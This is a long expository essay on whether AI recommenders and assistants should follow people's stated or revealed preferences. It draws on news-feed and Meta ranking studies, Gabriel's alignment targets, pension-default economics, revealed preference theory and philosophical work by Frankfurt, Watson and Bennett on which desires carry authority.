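# Should AI Follow What People Say They Value or What They Do?

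## What people say they value and what they do: the two kinds of evidence

Many AI systems choose things for people, such as the order of posts in a social media feed or the next video to play, and they increasingly act on a person's behalf. To choose well, such a system needs an estimate of what the person wants, which its designers can base on two kinds of evidence. A *revealed preference* is inferred from what a person chooses or does, such as which articles she opens. The term comes from economics, which has a long tradition of treating choices as the proper measure of what people want. A *stated preference* is one a person expresses in words, ratings or survey answers, whether or not she has thought about it.

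What people say they value can conflict with what they do. Suppose a woman installs a news app and tells it she wants serious reporting on politics and the economy, but over the next few months she mostly opens celebrity gossip. The app's designers must decide what to put at the top of her screen. She will get more gossip if they go by her clicks, and reporting that she may scroll past if they go by her words.

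It isn't obvious which record is misleading. She may have asked for politics because it was the respectable answer. She may open gossip because she is tired after work, or because she likes it and sees nothing wrong with that. Her behavior alone doesn't show which. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, notes that a person can finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

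The designers would like to know the reader's *considered preference*, meaning what she would endorse after reflection, but no log contains it. Studies try to measure it by asking people what they would "ideally" want, and a good deal of writing uses stated preferences as a substitute. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), for instance, describes stated preferences as proxies for what users would choose after careful thought. Some are, but a box ticked in two seconds during sign-up probably isn't. The reader may also wish that gossip did not attract her. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, argues that nobody can infer wishes of that kind from behavioral data, so a system meant to respect them could hardly avoid asking.

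### How far apart words and clicks are

Real readers are less divided than the woman in the example. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the declared interests of 698 users of a mobile news app with six months of their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 55% to 62% when interests were matched at random, depending on the method. Park also measured the overlap between each user's declared categories and three most-clicked categories by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.23, against 0.14 to 0.16 by chance. Users' declared interests were a fair guide to their main interest but a poor guide to the rest of their reading.

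Part of that mismatch comes from sparse data, since the overlap rose to 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks. The app may also contribute, because users could click only on what was on the screen, and about 65% of clicks came through headline sections, where editors or software had chosen what to feature.

Kim and colleagues compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 said they wanted in a social media feed with how they behaved in one. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and was told to react instinctively. Each then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to sources that the company NewsGuard rated as reliable, but they did not engage more with those sources in the timed feed. (*Engagement* is measured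 use of a service, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent.) The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who did not have one.

### Words versus behavior, quick versus reflective

The coin experiment also illustrates a confusion that runs through much of this literature, because its two measures differ in two ways at once. Choosing which outlets to follow is behavior, but it is also hurried by design, while dividing the coins is an explicit statement about an ideal. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gap would have shrunk or even reversed if participants had divided their coins in ten seconds, or had spent a quiet half hour choosing outlets.

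Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind, System 1, and a slow, effortful kind, System 2. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioral signals disproportionately reflect System 1, especially when people produce them in great volume. This is plausible for clicks in a feed, but it would be wrong to treat all behavior as impulsive and everything people say as considered.

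AI companies train chatbots partly on ratings such as the thumbs-up. A thumbs-up is an explicit judgment, but it takes only a moment and may record nothing more than a pleasant feeling. Choosing whom to follow is behavior, but people usually give it some thought. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, classes reading the Facebook news feed as a more intuitive behavior and adding friends as a more deliberate one. It also describes two conflicting behaviors among Netflix users, who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends.

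| | Quick | More reflective |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Thumbs-up; star rating; interests ticked at sign-up | Written description of the feed one wants; answer about one's ideal feed |
| **Behavior** | Click; pause while scrolling | Following an account; adding a film to a watch list |

A designer who replaces clicks with thumbs-ups has moved from behavior to words, but the thumbs-ups may be no more reflective than the clicks. She can get more reflective evidence without asking questions, by giving follows more weight than clicks or, as Morewedge and colleagues suggest, by learning from behavior over a longer period.

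### How either signal enters a system's objective

A *ranking algorithm* is a program that orders posts, articles or other items for each user, usually by a predicted score. The choice between words and behavior comes down to what goes into that score. Here is an invented example with three articles. For each one the system has an estimate of the probability that the reader will click, and an estimate, also between 0 and 1, of the value she would say the article has for her. The designers pick a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and compute

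score = *w* × click probability + (1 − *w*) × stated value.

| Article | Click probability | Stated value | Score | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 0.65 | At *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4*w* | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Recipe | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.2*w* | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Policy report | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7*w* | 0.55 | 0.445 | 0.34 |

The policy report comes first when *w* is below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the report and the recipe tie at 0.48. The recipe, which nobody would consider a vice or a duty, then leads until *w* reaches two thirds (about 0.67), and above that the gossip comes first. A small change in *w*, a number the reader will never see, can therefore reorder her whole front page.

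The weight also has meaning only relative to the scales it multiplies. Suppose the reader rates cautiously and all her stated values come out half as large: 0.1 for the gossip, 0.3 for the recipe and 0.45 for the report. Her order of preference is the same, but the gossip now leads whenever *w* is above 0.5. Weighting words and behavior equally is therefore not neutral, because how much each one counts depends on how the designers measured it.

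Large platforms use both kinds of evidence. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, explained that the company combines predictions based on behavior with others based on surveys because no single prediction is a perfect gauge of a post's value. One survey asks whether a post was "worth your time", and according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, predictions from the answers are combined with the rest into a single relevance score.

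Nobody can ask every user about every item. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a way around this for short videos. Each day, the company picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers group the answers into two classes and train a small model to predict them for everyone else. The final ranking formula then uses these predictions as an additional input.

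When Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a match for someone's interests, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. With a small new model, they agreed 63.2% of the time, so it was still wrong in more than a third of such cases. The model uses the main system's predictions of what people will do as inputs, so the "stated" signal is itself partly a reading of behavior. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Because both rose, the test is weak evidence of what Meta would do if they conflicted.

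In October 2026 Facebook began accepting requests in users' own words, which Meta combines with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when such a request conflicts with what the person later clicks on. Threads, Meta's text-based network, uses a time limit. A user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and names a topic she wants more or less of, and the adjustment lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Trattner would let a soft request such as "show less" adapt to later behavior. He argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its full stated term unless the user herself changes it, so that one idle click can't undo her decision.

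### The risks on each side

A system that relies on behavior may copy conduct that people disavow, treating a compulsion or a prejudice as something they want. Relying on what people say exposes the system to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Kim and colleagues had participants design feeds for an invented person partly to reduce this bias. Designers who hold back the gossip because they think the report is better for the reader risk *paternalism*, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. *Manipulation* means influencing a person in a way that bypasses or subverts their reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It is a risk whichever content the system promotes, since the tricks that win clicks for gossip could also push the reader toward the policy report.

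What people say is not sufficient evidence either, because even an honest person may not know what to say. Morewedge and colleagues severely criticize revealed preference, but they still reject replacing behavior entirely with stated preferences because people often cannot explain what they prefer.

### Gabriel's list of things an AI could follow

An AI system could be *aligned* with, or designed to follow, something other than people's words or behavior. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a paper by a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, sets out six things a system could be aligned with and raises difficulties for each.

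1. Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do. The danger is literalism. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did.
2. Expressed intentions: the AI does what the person means. That takes a broad grasp of language and culture, and people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things.
3. Revealed preferences: the AI does what her behavior shows she prefers. Many different sets of goals fit the same behavior, and everyday choices contain little information about rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less.
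4. Ideal preferences, which the body of the paper calls informed preferences: the AI does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Designers then have to correct the preferences they observe, and a rational, informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else.
5. Interests: the AI does what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of this, health and security for example, but one person's interest does not settle what she may do to others.
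6. Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Someone must still decide which values, and whose.

Stated preference is not a separate item on the list. If the reader tells the app to stop showing gossip, she is giving an instruction, but if she says in a survey that an article was worth her time, she is giving an opinion, and the designers decide what, if anything, to do about it. Considered preference is closest to the fourth item. The last two items involve standards that neither her clicks nor her words can settle alone.

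Gabriel favors the sixth because moral principles can combine the others. For example, an AI might follow a person's directions within limits that protect other people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining them more narrowly, as the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely means to something else. With this definition, researchers can at least ask people about particular choices they have made.

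*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behavior, under revealed preferences. It suggests that methods that try to remove the effects of cognitive bias aim at informed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

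Researchers have still relied largely on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 79% figure is uncertain because annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and chance alone would produce agreement about two thirds of the time. The sample also leans toward preferences because the researchers gathered it from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback.

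## Pension defaults and the theory that choices reveal preferences

Retirement saving is a good test of the economists' view that choices show what people want. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay part of their salary into, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Under *automatic enrollment*, they are in the plan unless they opt out. Employees have the same options under both systems, which differ only in the *default*, what happens if an employee does nothing.

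Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically on April 1, 1998. By default, these employees paid 3% of their salary into a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. They could opt out, or change the rate or the fund, at any time. People hired during the previous year still had to sign up. Madrian and Shea compared the two groups when each had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, and found that 37% of those who had to sign up were in the plan, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically.

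On the same day, the company also dropped a one-year waiting period, which might have explained part of the difference. To check, the researchers compared employees who had waited the full year with others who could join sooner. Employees in both groups had to sign up to join. After 15 to 27 months, the participation rates were 48.7% and 49.4%, so the waiting period seems to have mattered very little.

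The study didn't observe anyone under both arrangements. But the two groups were similar, so if automatic enrollment put nobody off saving, the figures imply that roughly 37% of the workforce would save under either arrangement, 14% would save under neither, and 49% would follow the default. A program would infer that this last group wanted to keep their salary if it learned from the sign-up years, and that they wanted to save if it learned from the later years.

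The default also held some people's saving down. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, and 76% of automatically enrolled participants contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants chose. Much of the fall came from new savers entering at 3%, but Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of the employees hired under the new system would have joined anyway and picked a different rate. Multiplying participation by the average contribution suggests that saving across all employees rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%, a far smaller increase than the one in participation. Madrian and Shea attributed the default's effect partly to inertia and partly to employees treating it as investment advice from the company.

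### Whether the extra saving lasts

The 2001 journal version of the study includes a warning that automatic enrollment might reduce total 401(k) savings after a few years, because so many people stay at the low default rate. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes this warning, which was based on simulations in an earlier draft.

Later evidence is less gloomy, but the long-run gain looks small. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year on the job, much as early research had encouraged people to do, gave an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. Following contributions for longer and accounting for people leaving their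 jobs reduced the estimate to 0.6%. The estimate was also 0.6% for the four firms that introduced only automatic enrollment. The calculation assumes that people who leave behave the same way in their next job, under the same kind of plan, and nine firms is a small sample.

The gain shrinks partly because many people who have to sign up eventually do. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among employees hired before automatic enrollment rose from about 25% in the first month to about 80% by the twentieth. Choi and colleagues also cite work on 46 plans by the economist Taha Choukhmane. He estimated that, among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrollment stopped adding to cumulative contributions after the first year, because workers who weren't automatically enrolled chose higher rates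 over time.

Job changes account for much of the rest. Some employees leave before they fully own their employer's matching contributions, and departing workers at the firms Choi and colleagues studied cashed out 42% of their balances.

The late sign-ups and the cash withdrawals support different conclusions about what the workers wanted. The late sign-ups suggest that many of the undecided 49% did want to save and hadn't got round to it. The withdrawals suggest that some people never wanted the money locked away, although someone between jobs may need cash without regretting that she saved it. Choi and colleagues also mention that the same weakness for immediate rewards that keeps people from signing up may lead them to spend the money once they can reach it. Economists had not settled the question when Congress passed the SECURE 2.0 Act, which requires most 401(k) plans established after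 December 29, 2022 to enroll employees automatically.

### Samuelson's test

Choices were supposed to make such questions answerable. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. Its basic idea is that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Older theories started from a person's preferences, often for pleasure, and derived her choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and uses a preference ordering only as a formal way to represent them.

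Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B on one occasion does not reveal a preference for B over A on another (paraphrased from Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). In this invented example, the shopper spends her whole budget each week. Basket A holds 2 coffees and 6 sandwiches, and basket B holds 6 coffees and 2 sandwiches.

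| | Coffee | Sandwich | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | $14 | $10 | A |
| Week 2, consistent | $1 | $3 | $20 | $12 | B |
| Week 2, inconsistent | $2 | $1 | $10 | $14 | B |

In week 1 she could have had B for $10 and bought A for $14, so she reveals a preference for A. In the consistent version of week 2, she has $12 to spend and A costs $20, so buying B is consistent with preferring A. In the inconsistent version, she spends $14 on B although A costs only $10. She has now chosen each basket when she could have afforded the other. Either her tastes changed between the two purchases or no single ranking of the baskets explains what she did.

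In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to longer chains, so that someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not reveal one for C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that, for any finite list of prices and purchases, a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when there is a *utility function*, a numerical score for every basket, that the purchases maximize. An economist may then describe the shopper as if she were pursuing a consistent goal. That goal may still be bad for her, since choices that ruin her health can also meet the condition.

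The 49% seem to fail because they could save or not save under both arrangements, yet they would have ended up saving under one and not under the other. A defender of the theory can answer that signing up and opting out take effort, which people weigh like any other drawback. Choukhmane built a model of this kind, in which each switch costs $250, employees change jobs often, and they come to own the matching money only gradually. In the model, new employees don't bother to join, those already enrolled don't bother to leave, and people outside the plan join later, when the match is worth more to them.

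This model explains the delays well. The company Madrian and Shea studied did not match contributions in the first year, so employees who put off joining lost little. But $250 is a lot for a form or a phone call, and some of that figure may reflect procrastination. Even if the model is right, staying with the default shows only that neither alternative was worth $250 of bother to employees, which is weak evidence of whether they wanted to save.

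### The case for trusting choices

*Consumer sovereignty* is the principle that people's own choices should decide what counts as good for them, rather than somebody else's opinion of what they need. The economist Murray Rothbard held an extreme version. His *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends Irving Fisher's remark that each individual acts as he desires as absolutely valid. Critics called this a tautology, and it gives an employer little help in choosing a pension default, because whichever one she sets, the 49% will by definition be acting as they desire.

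The practical case for relying on choices is much stronger. An employee gives up nothing by telling a survey that she ought to save more. If she puts 6% of her salary into a pension, she can't spend that money this month, so her decision carries information that her answer may not. She also knows things about her finances that outsiders don't. She may be paying 20% interest on a credit card, in which case a money market fund is a poor place for her money, or she may be expecting an inheritance.

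The company's default shows that someone who corrects other people's choices can be badly informed and can have a stake in the correction. It enrolled people at 3% of salary, although after a year it would match half of the first 6% they contributed, and about three quarters of participants who had signed up for themselves contributed 6% or more. An employee who would have chosen 6% but stayed at 3% gave up matching money worth 1.5% of her salary every year once she qualified for it, and the company paid out less.

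Choice is also hard to replace as a measure of welfare. Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual problems, and he prefers to define welfare in terms of choice. There is also a practical problem, because people's ratings of their own lives change with whatever they happen to be thinking about.

All of this supports inferring preferences from deliberate choices that involve giving something up much better than it supports inferring them from defaults. An employee who chooses to contribute 6% has given something up on the basis of what she knows. An employee who never opened the letter about the pension plan has made no such choice, but the two may have the same contribution record.

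### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that even deliberate choices can mislead, because people may follow a social norm instead of their own ranking of the outcomes. He added that people may also choose without much thought. He complained that economists exaggerated the difficulty of learning what people want by talking to them and underestimated the difficulty of inferring it from what they do.

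Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and would act to stop it, your concern is commitment. When a person acts from commitment, we can't infer from her choice what makes her better off.

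An employee might opt out of the pension plan to send the 3% to her parents, out of duty and without pleasure. Her decision is costly and well informed, and it could satisfy every axiom of revealed preference proposed since Samuelson, but it doesn't show that she is better off without a pension. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists expected a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behavior. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

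The objection counts against inferring the employee's welfare from her choice, but it gives the employer no reason to stop her from making it. If anything, a choice made from duty deserves more respect than a whim. Consumer sovereignty still holds as a rule about who decides, even though the objection somewhat weakens it as a theory of what is good for people.

### Ranking only what people never reverse

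*Behavioral welfare economics* tries to judge what makes people better off when their choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a paper that reached its final journal form in 2009, keep choice as the standard but ask less of it. They describe each decision by the options available and by an *ancillary condition*, a circumstance such as the default or the time of day that may affect the choice but that, in the planner's view, has no bearing on which option is better. Their rule is then that

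x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y, under any ancillary condition, when x is available.

The rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and someone offered the person all three. She could not choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available, but she has to choose one. The rule also never overrules her, since an option she chooses from a set cannot rank below anything else in that set. No rule with that property can make more comparisons. If another rule ranked A above B where this one does not, she must have chosen B on some occasion when A was available, so that rule would imply that she had chosen wrongly.

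In the pension plan, the default is the ancillary condition. Saving ranks above not saving for the 37% who would save under either default, and below it for the 14% who would decline under either. The rule ranks neither option above the other for the remaining 49%, because their choice depends on the default. These employees aren't necessarily indifferent, and some may care a great deal, but their choices don't show which option they prefer. The employer therefore cannot defend either default as an improvement for the people whose behavior it changes.

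Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the street after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that a visitor wants to be run over, because she wasn't paying attention to the traffic. The economist therefore sets that choice aside and relies on choices she made while watching the traffic. On this definition, a mistake is a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices under sound conditions. Evidence that conditions are suspect may come from outside the choices themselves, for instance from brain research, a simple test of what the person knew, or her own statement that she had overlooked something.

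What people say therefore still matters, as evidence about which of their choices to trust. In the pension case, the result depends on which mistake the evidence reveals. If employees who failed to sign up did not know that the plan was open to them, a planner would disregard those refusals and rank saving higher. If automatically enrolled employees stayed because they thought the company had worked out that 3% was right for them, the planner would disregard those acceptances instead. Madrian and Shea found some signs of this second misunderstanding. If the planner disregards both sets of choices, none remain to base a ranking on. In such extreme cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to use the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound, which they acknowledge is paternalism.

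Procrastination is harder to discard. An employee who intends every month to sign up next month, and every month prefers to have the money now, may understand her options perfectly well. Bernheim and Rangel note that one can argue for trusting either the choice she makes in advance, away from temptation, or the one she makes on the day, when she feels the need for the money. Her pattern of choices doesn't show which to trust. They also doubt that asking her to pick between the two would help, because her answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and under a particular presentation. Anyone who hopes to find a considered preference by asking people to reflect faces the same difficulty.

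### Whether there is an error-free chooser to find

Other economists want to correct much more than misunderstandings. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing options or changing their cost much. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who hold the view explain in detail how the shell causes mistakes, but they assume without argument that the agent inside is rational.

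In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who were given a mug and then asked what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it is unclear which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but it doesn't follow that the healthier snack was the right choice. Even without the influence of ownership or hunger, a person may have no underlying preference.

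Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity is making one, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. Some pension mistakes are also clear. An employee who thinks there is no employer match when there is one is wrong about a fact, and anyone can correct her. But how much she should give up at 30 to be comfortable at 75 is more like the mug case. The objection is therefore most damaging to the demand for complete self-control, which requires an answer to that question. It is less damaging to an approach that corrects only misunderstandings about the options, though that approach leaves many people's preferences unranked.

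The critics took the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who disputed their criticism, and they answered him in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), Beck offers a way to keep purification without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Correcting her preferences could then mean making them consistent with one another. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't determine a price for the mug. A student could become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between, and consistency alone gives her no reason to favor any of them.

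Sugden himself gives up the search for true preferences. His 2004 paper, *The Opportunity Criterion*, defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. In his view, what matters is that people have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if that keeps changing. This avoids having to say which price for the mug is correct. But it gives little help to an employer who has to choose a default, because employees have practically the same opportunities under either one.

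The proposal has more bearing on locking savings away. Choi and colleagues suggest that making money from previous jobs harder to access might substantially increase retirement saving. If opportunity is the standard, this restriction is a loss even for an employee who knows she would otherwise spend the money and wants somebody to stop her.

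## The unwilling addict and Huckleberry Finn: which of a person's desires have authority

An employee who wants somebody to stop her from spending her pension savings wants to spend the money, but she also wants not to act on that desire. Philosophers call this wish about her own desire a *second-order desire*. Wanting not to want a cigarette is another example. The idea is best known from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which tries to explain how one of two conflicting desires can be more truly a person's own. Gary Watson published an objection in 1975, and his anthology *Free Will* (Watson, 1982) contains both papers.

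### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same physical addiction and cravings that none of them can resist. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and fights it in every way he can think of, but always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*, which means wanting a particular desire to lead to action. By forming it, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own, so he can sensibly complain that the craving is a force other than himself and that he takes the drug against his will.

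The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. According to Frankfurt, he takes the drug freely although his will isn't free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. Scanlon calls it a coincidence that the desire this man acts on is the one he wants to act on. The remaining addict is a *wanton*, someone with no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, and may feel some urge to refrain, but he doesn't care which urge he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and possibly some adults.

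Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but is quite sure he doesn't want to take the drug.

A list of doses would not distinguish the three addicts, but a fuller record of their behavior might, because the unwilling addict keeps trying to quit. Similarly, the clicks on gossip by the woman with the news app fit any of the three descriptions, but if she had deleted the app twice and reinstalled it, that would be some evidence that she was an unwilling reader. However, plenty of people wish they were different and never do anything about it, so their behavior wouldn't reveal that wish.

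For Frankfurt, endorsing a desire makes it a person's own but doesn't make it a good desire to have. He says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these need not reflect any moral view. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) describes people as able to step back from what is going on in their minds, observe it, and approve or disapprove. It is still unclear why their approval of a desire should count for more than the desire itself.

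### Watson's objection

Watson objects that a second-order volition is just one more desire in the conflict between the addict's craving and his wish to refrain. Being about another desire gives it no special authority. The addict might not care whether it wins, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires. He could form a third-order desire to settle the matter, but the same question arises about that one.

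Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it by identifying "decisively" with a desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want that. Watson replied that this is either arbitrary or an admission that the levels don't matter. If a decisive commitment merely means refusing to ask further questions, the man could have stopped at any level. If the commitment itself gives a desire its standing, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Someone considering a job offer usually asks whether the job is worth taking, and seldom asks which of her desires she wants to be moved by.

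Watson's own account separates desiring from valuing. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks there is anything to be said for the act. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She judges what she should do based on those values, and she acts unfreely when a desire moves her to act against that judgment.

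A person's appetites can agree with her values. Watson points out that people value meals partly because they get hungry, and that most would be sorry to replace dinner with nourishing capsules. Similarly, a reader who likes gossip and thinks the pleasure is worth having has no conflict between what she desires and what she values.

Watson also explains why values have authority. A person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, and if she gave up all of them she would have no standpoint left. This is better than Frankfurt's reply, but it shows only that she needs some values, which somebody else may have instilled in her. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens in the novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to like their lives, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He admits that the problem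 applies equally to his own theory. On either account, people could count as free even if a skilled manipulator had shaped what they approve of.

Finding out what a person values is also harder than the definition makes it seem. Watson notes that a strong desire can temporarily influence a person's judgment of what is good, and he calls the idea that most people have an articulate conception of the good "something of a fiction". Someone answering a questionnaire about their values may therefore make up a philosophy on the spot.

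Frankfurt kept revising his answer, moving from decisive commitment to "wholeheartedness" and "satisfaction". Peeters traces these changes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* and doubts that the additions solve the problem. In the 1980s Frankfurt compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who stops after two checks because she is confident that a third would give the same result isn't stopping arbitrarily. Later he suggested that a person is satisfied with a desire when she has no interest in changing her attitude to it. This ends the regress, since having no such interest isn't a further desire that needs endorsing. But an addict too exhausted to keep fighting a desire may also have no interest in changing her attitude to it.

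Michael Bratman argued instead that a desire has authority when a person has a settled plan or policy of treating it as a reason in her deliberations. Such policies have authority because they give her life coherence over time. The reader, for example, might adopt a policy of giving no weight on weekdays to the desire for gossip. Bratman's view explains why a resolution that someone has lived by for years should count for more than a passing wish to be a better person, but a policy can have this authority and still be a bad one.

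### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck becomes miserable. He believes, as everyone around him does, that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner has never harmed Huck. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels better. Then Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck slows down and feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he believes he did wrong, and blames his own weakness.

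Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, notes that Huck has principles and arguments for turning Jim in, and only feelings against it. Jim's words make Huck feel sick but, as far as he can see, give him no reason to change his mind. Bennett therefore reads the episode as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality, in which weakness of will leads Huck to do the right thing. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, took this to mean that irrationality had triumphed over reason, even if the result was good.

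Bennett thought people should sometimes act against their sympathies. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over. But he also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who lived up to his professed principles, with the result that several million people died. Himmler told SS generals that it was glorious to carry out mass murder while keeping one's human feelings, and the strain seems to have given him nausea and stomach convulsions.

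Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever is easiest at the time. That works for him because he is kind. Bennett thinks most people need principles for the days when they are angry, depressed or mean, and he recommends testing those principles against one's sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when the First World War turned him against the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett adds that people can't coherently call the morality they now accept bad, but they can assume it contains mistakes and stay open to whatever might expose them.

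In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly thinks that Bennett underrates Huck by treating him as a soft-hearted boy who does good by accident. On her reading, Huck's time with Jim gives him constant evidence that Jim is a person like himself, with the same language and superstitions. Huck never thinks this through, but he acts on it. At one point he surprises himself by apologizing to Jim, which was unthinkable in the society he came from. He can't bring himself to report Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes reporting him wrong. Arpaly calls such cases *inverse akrasia*, doing the right thing against one's own best judgment. She holds that people deserve praise for responding to the reasons that make an act right, whether or not they recognize them as moral reasons.

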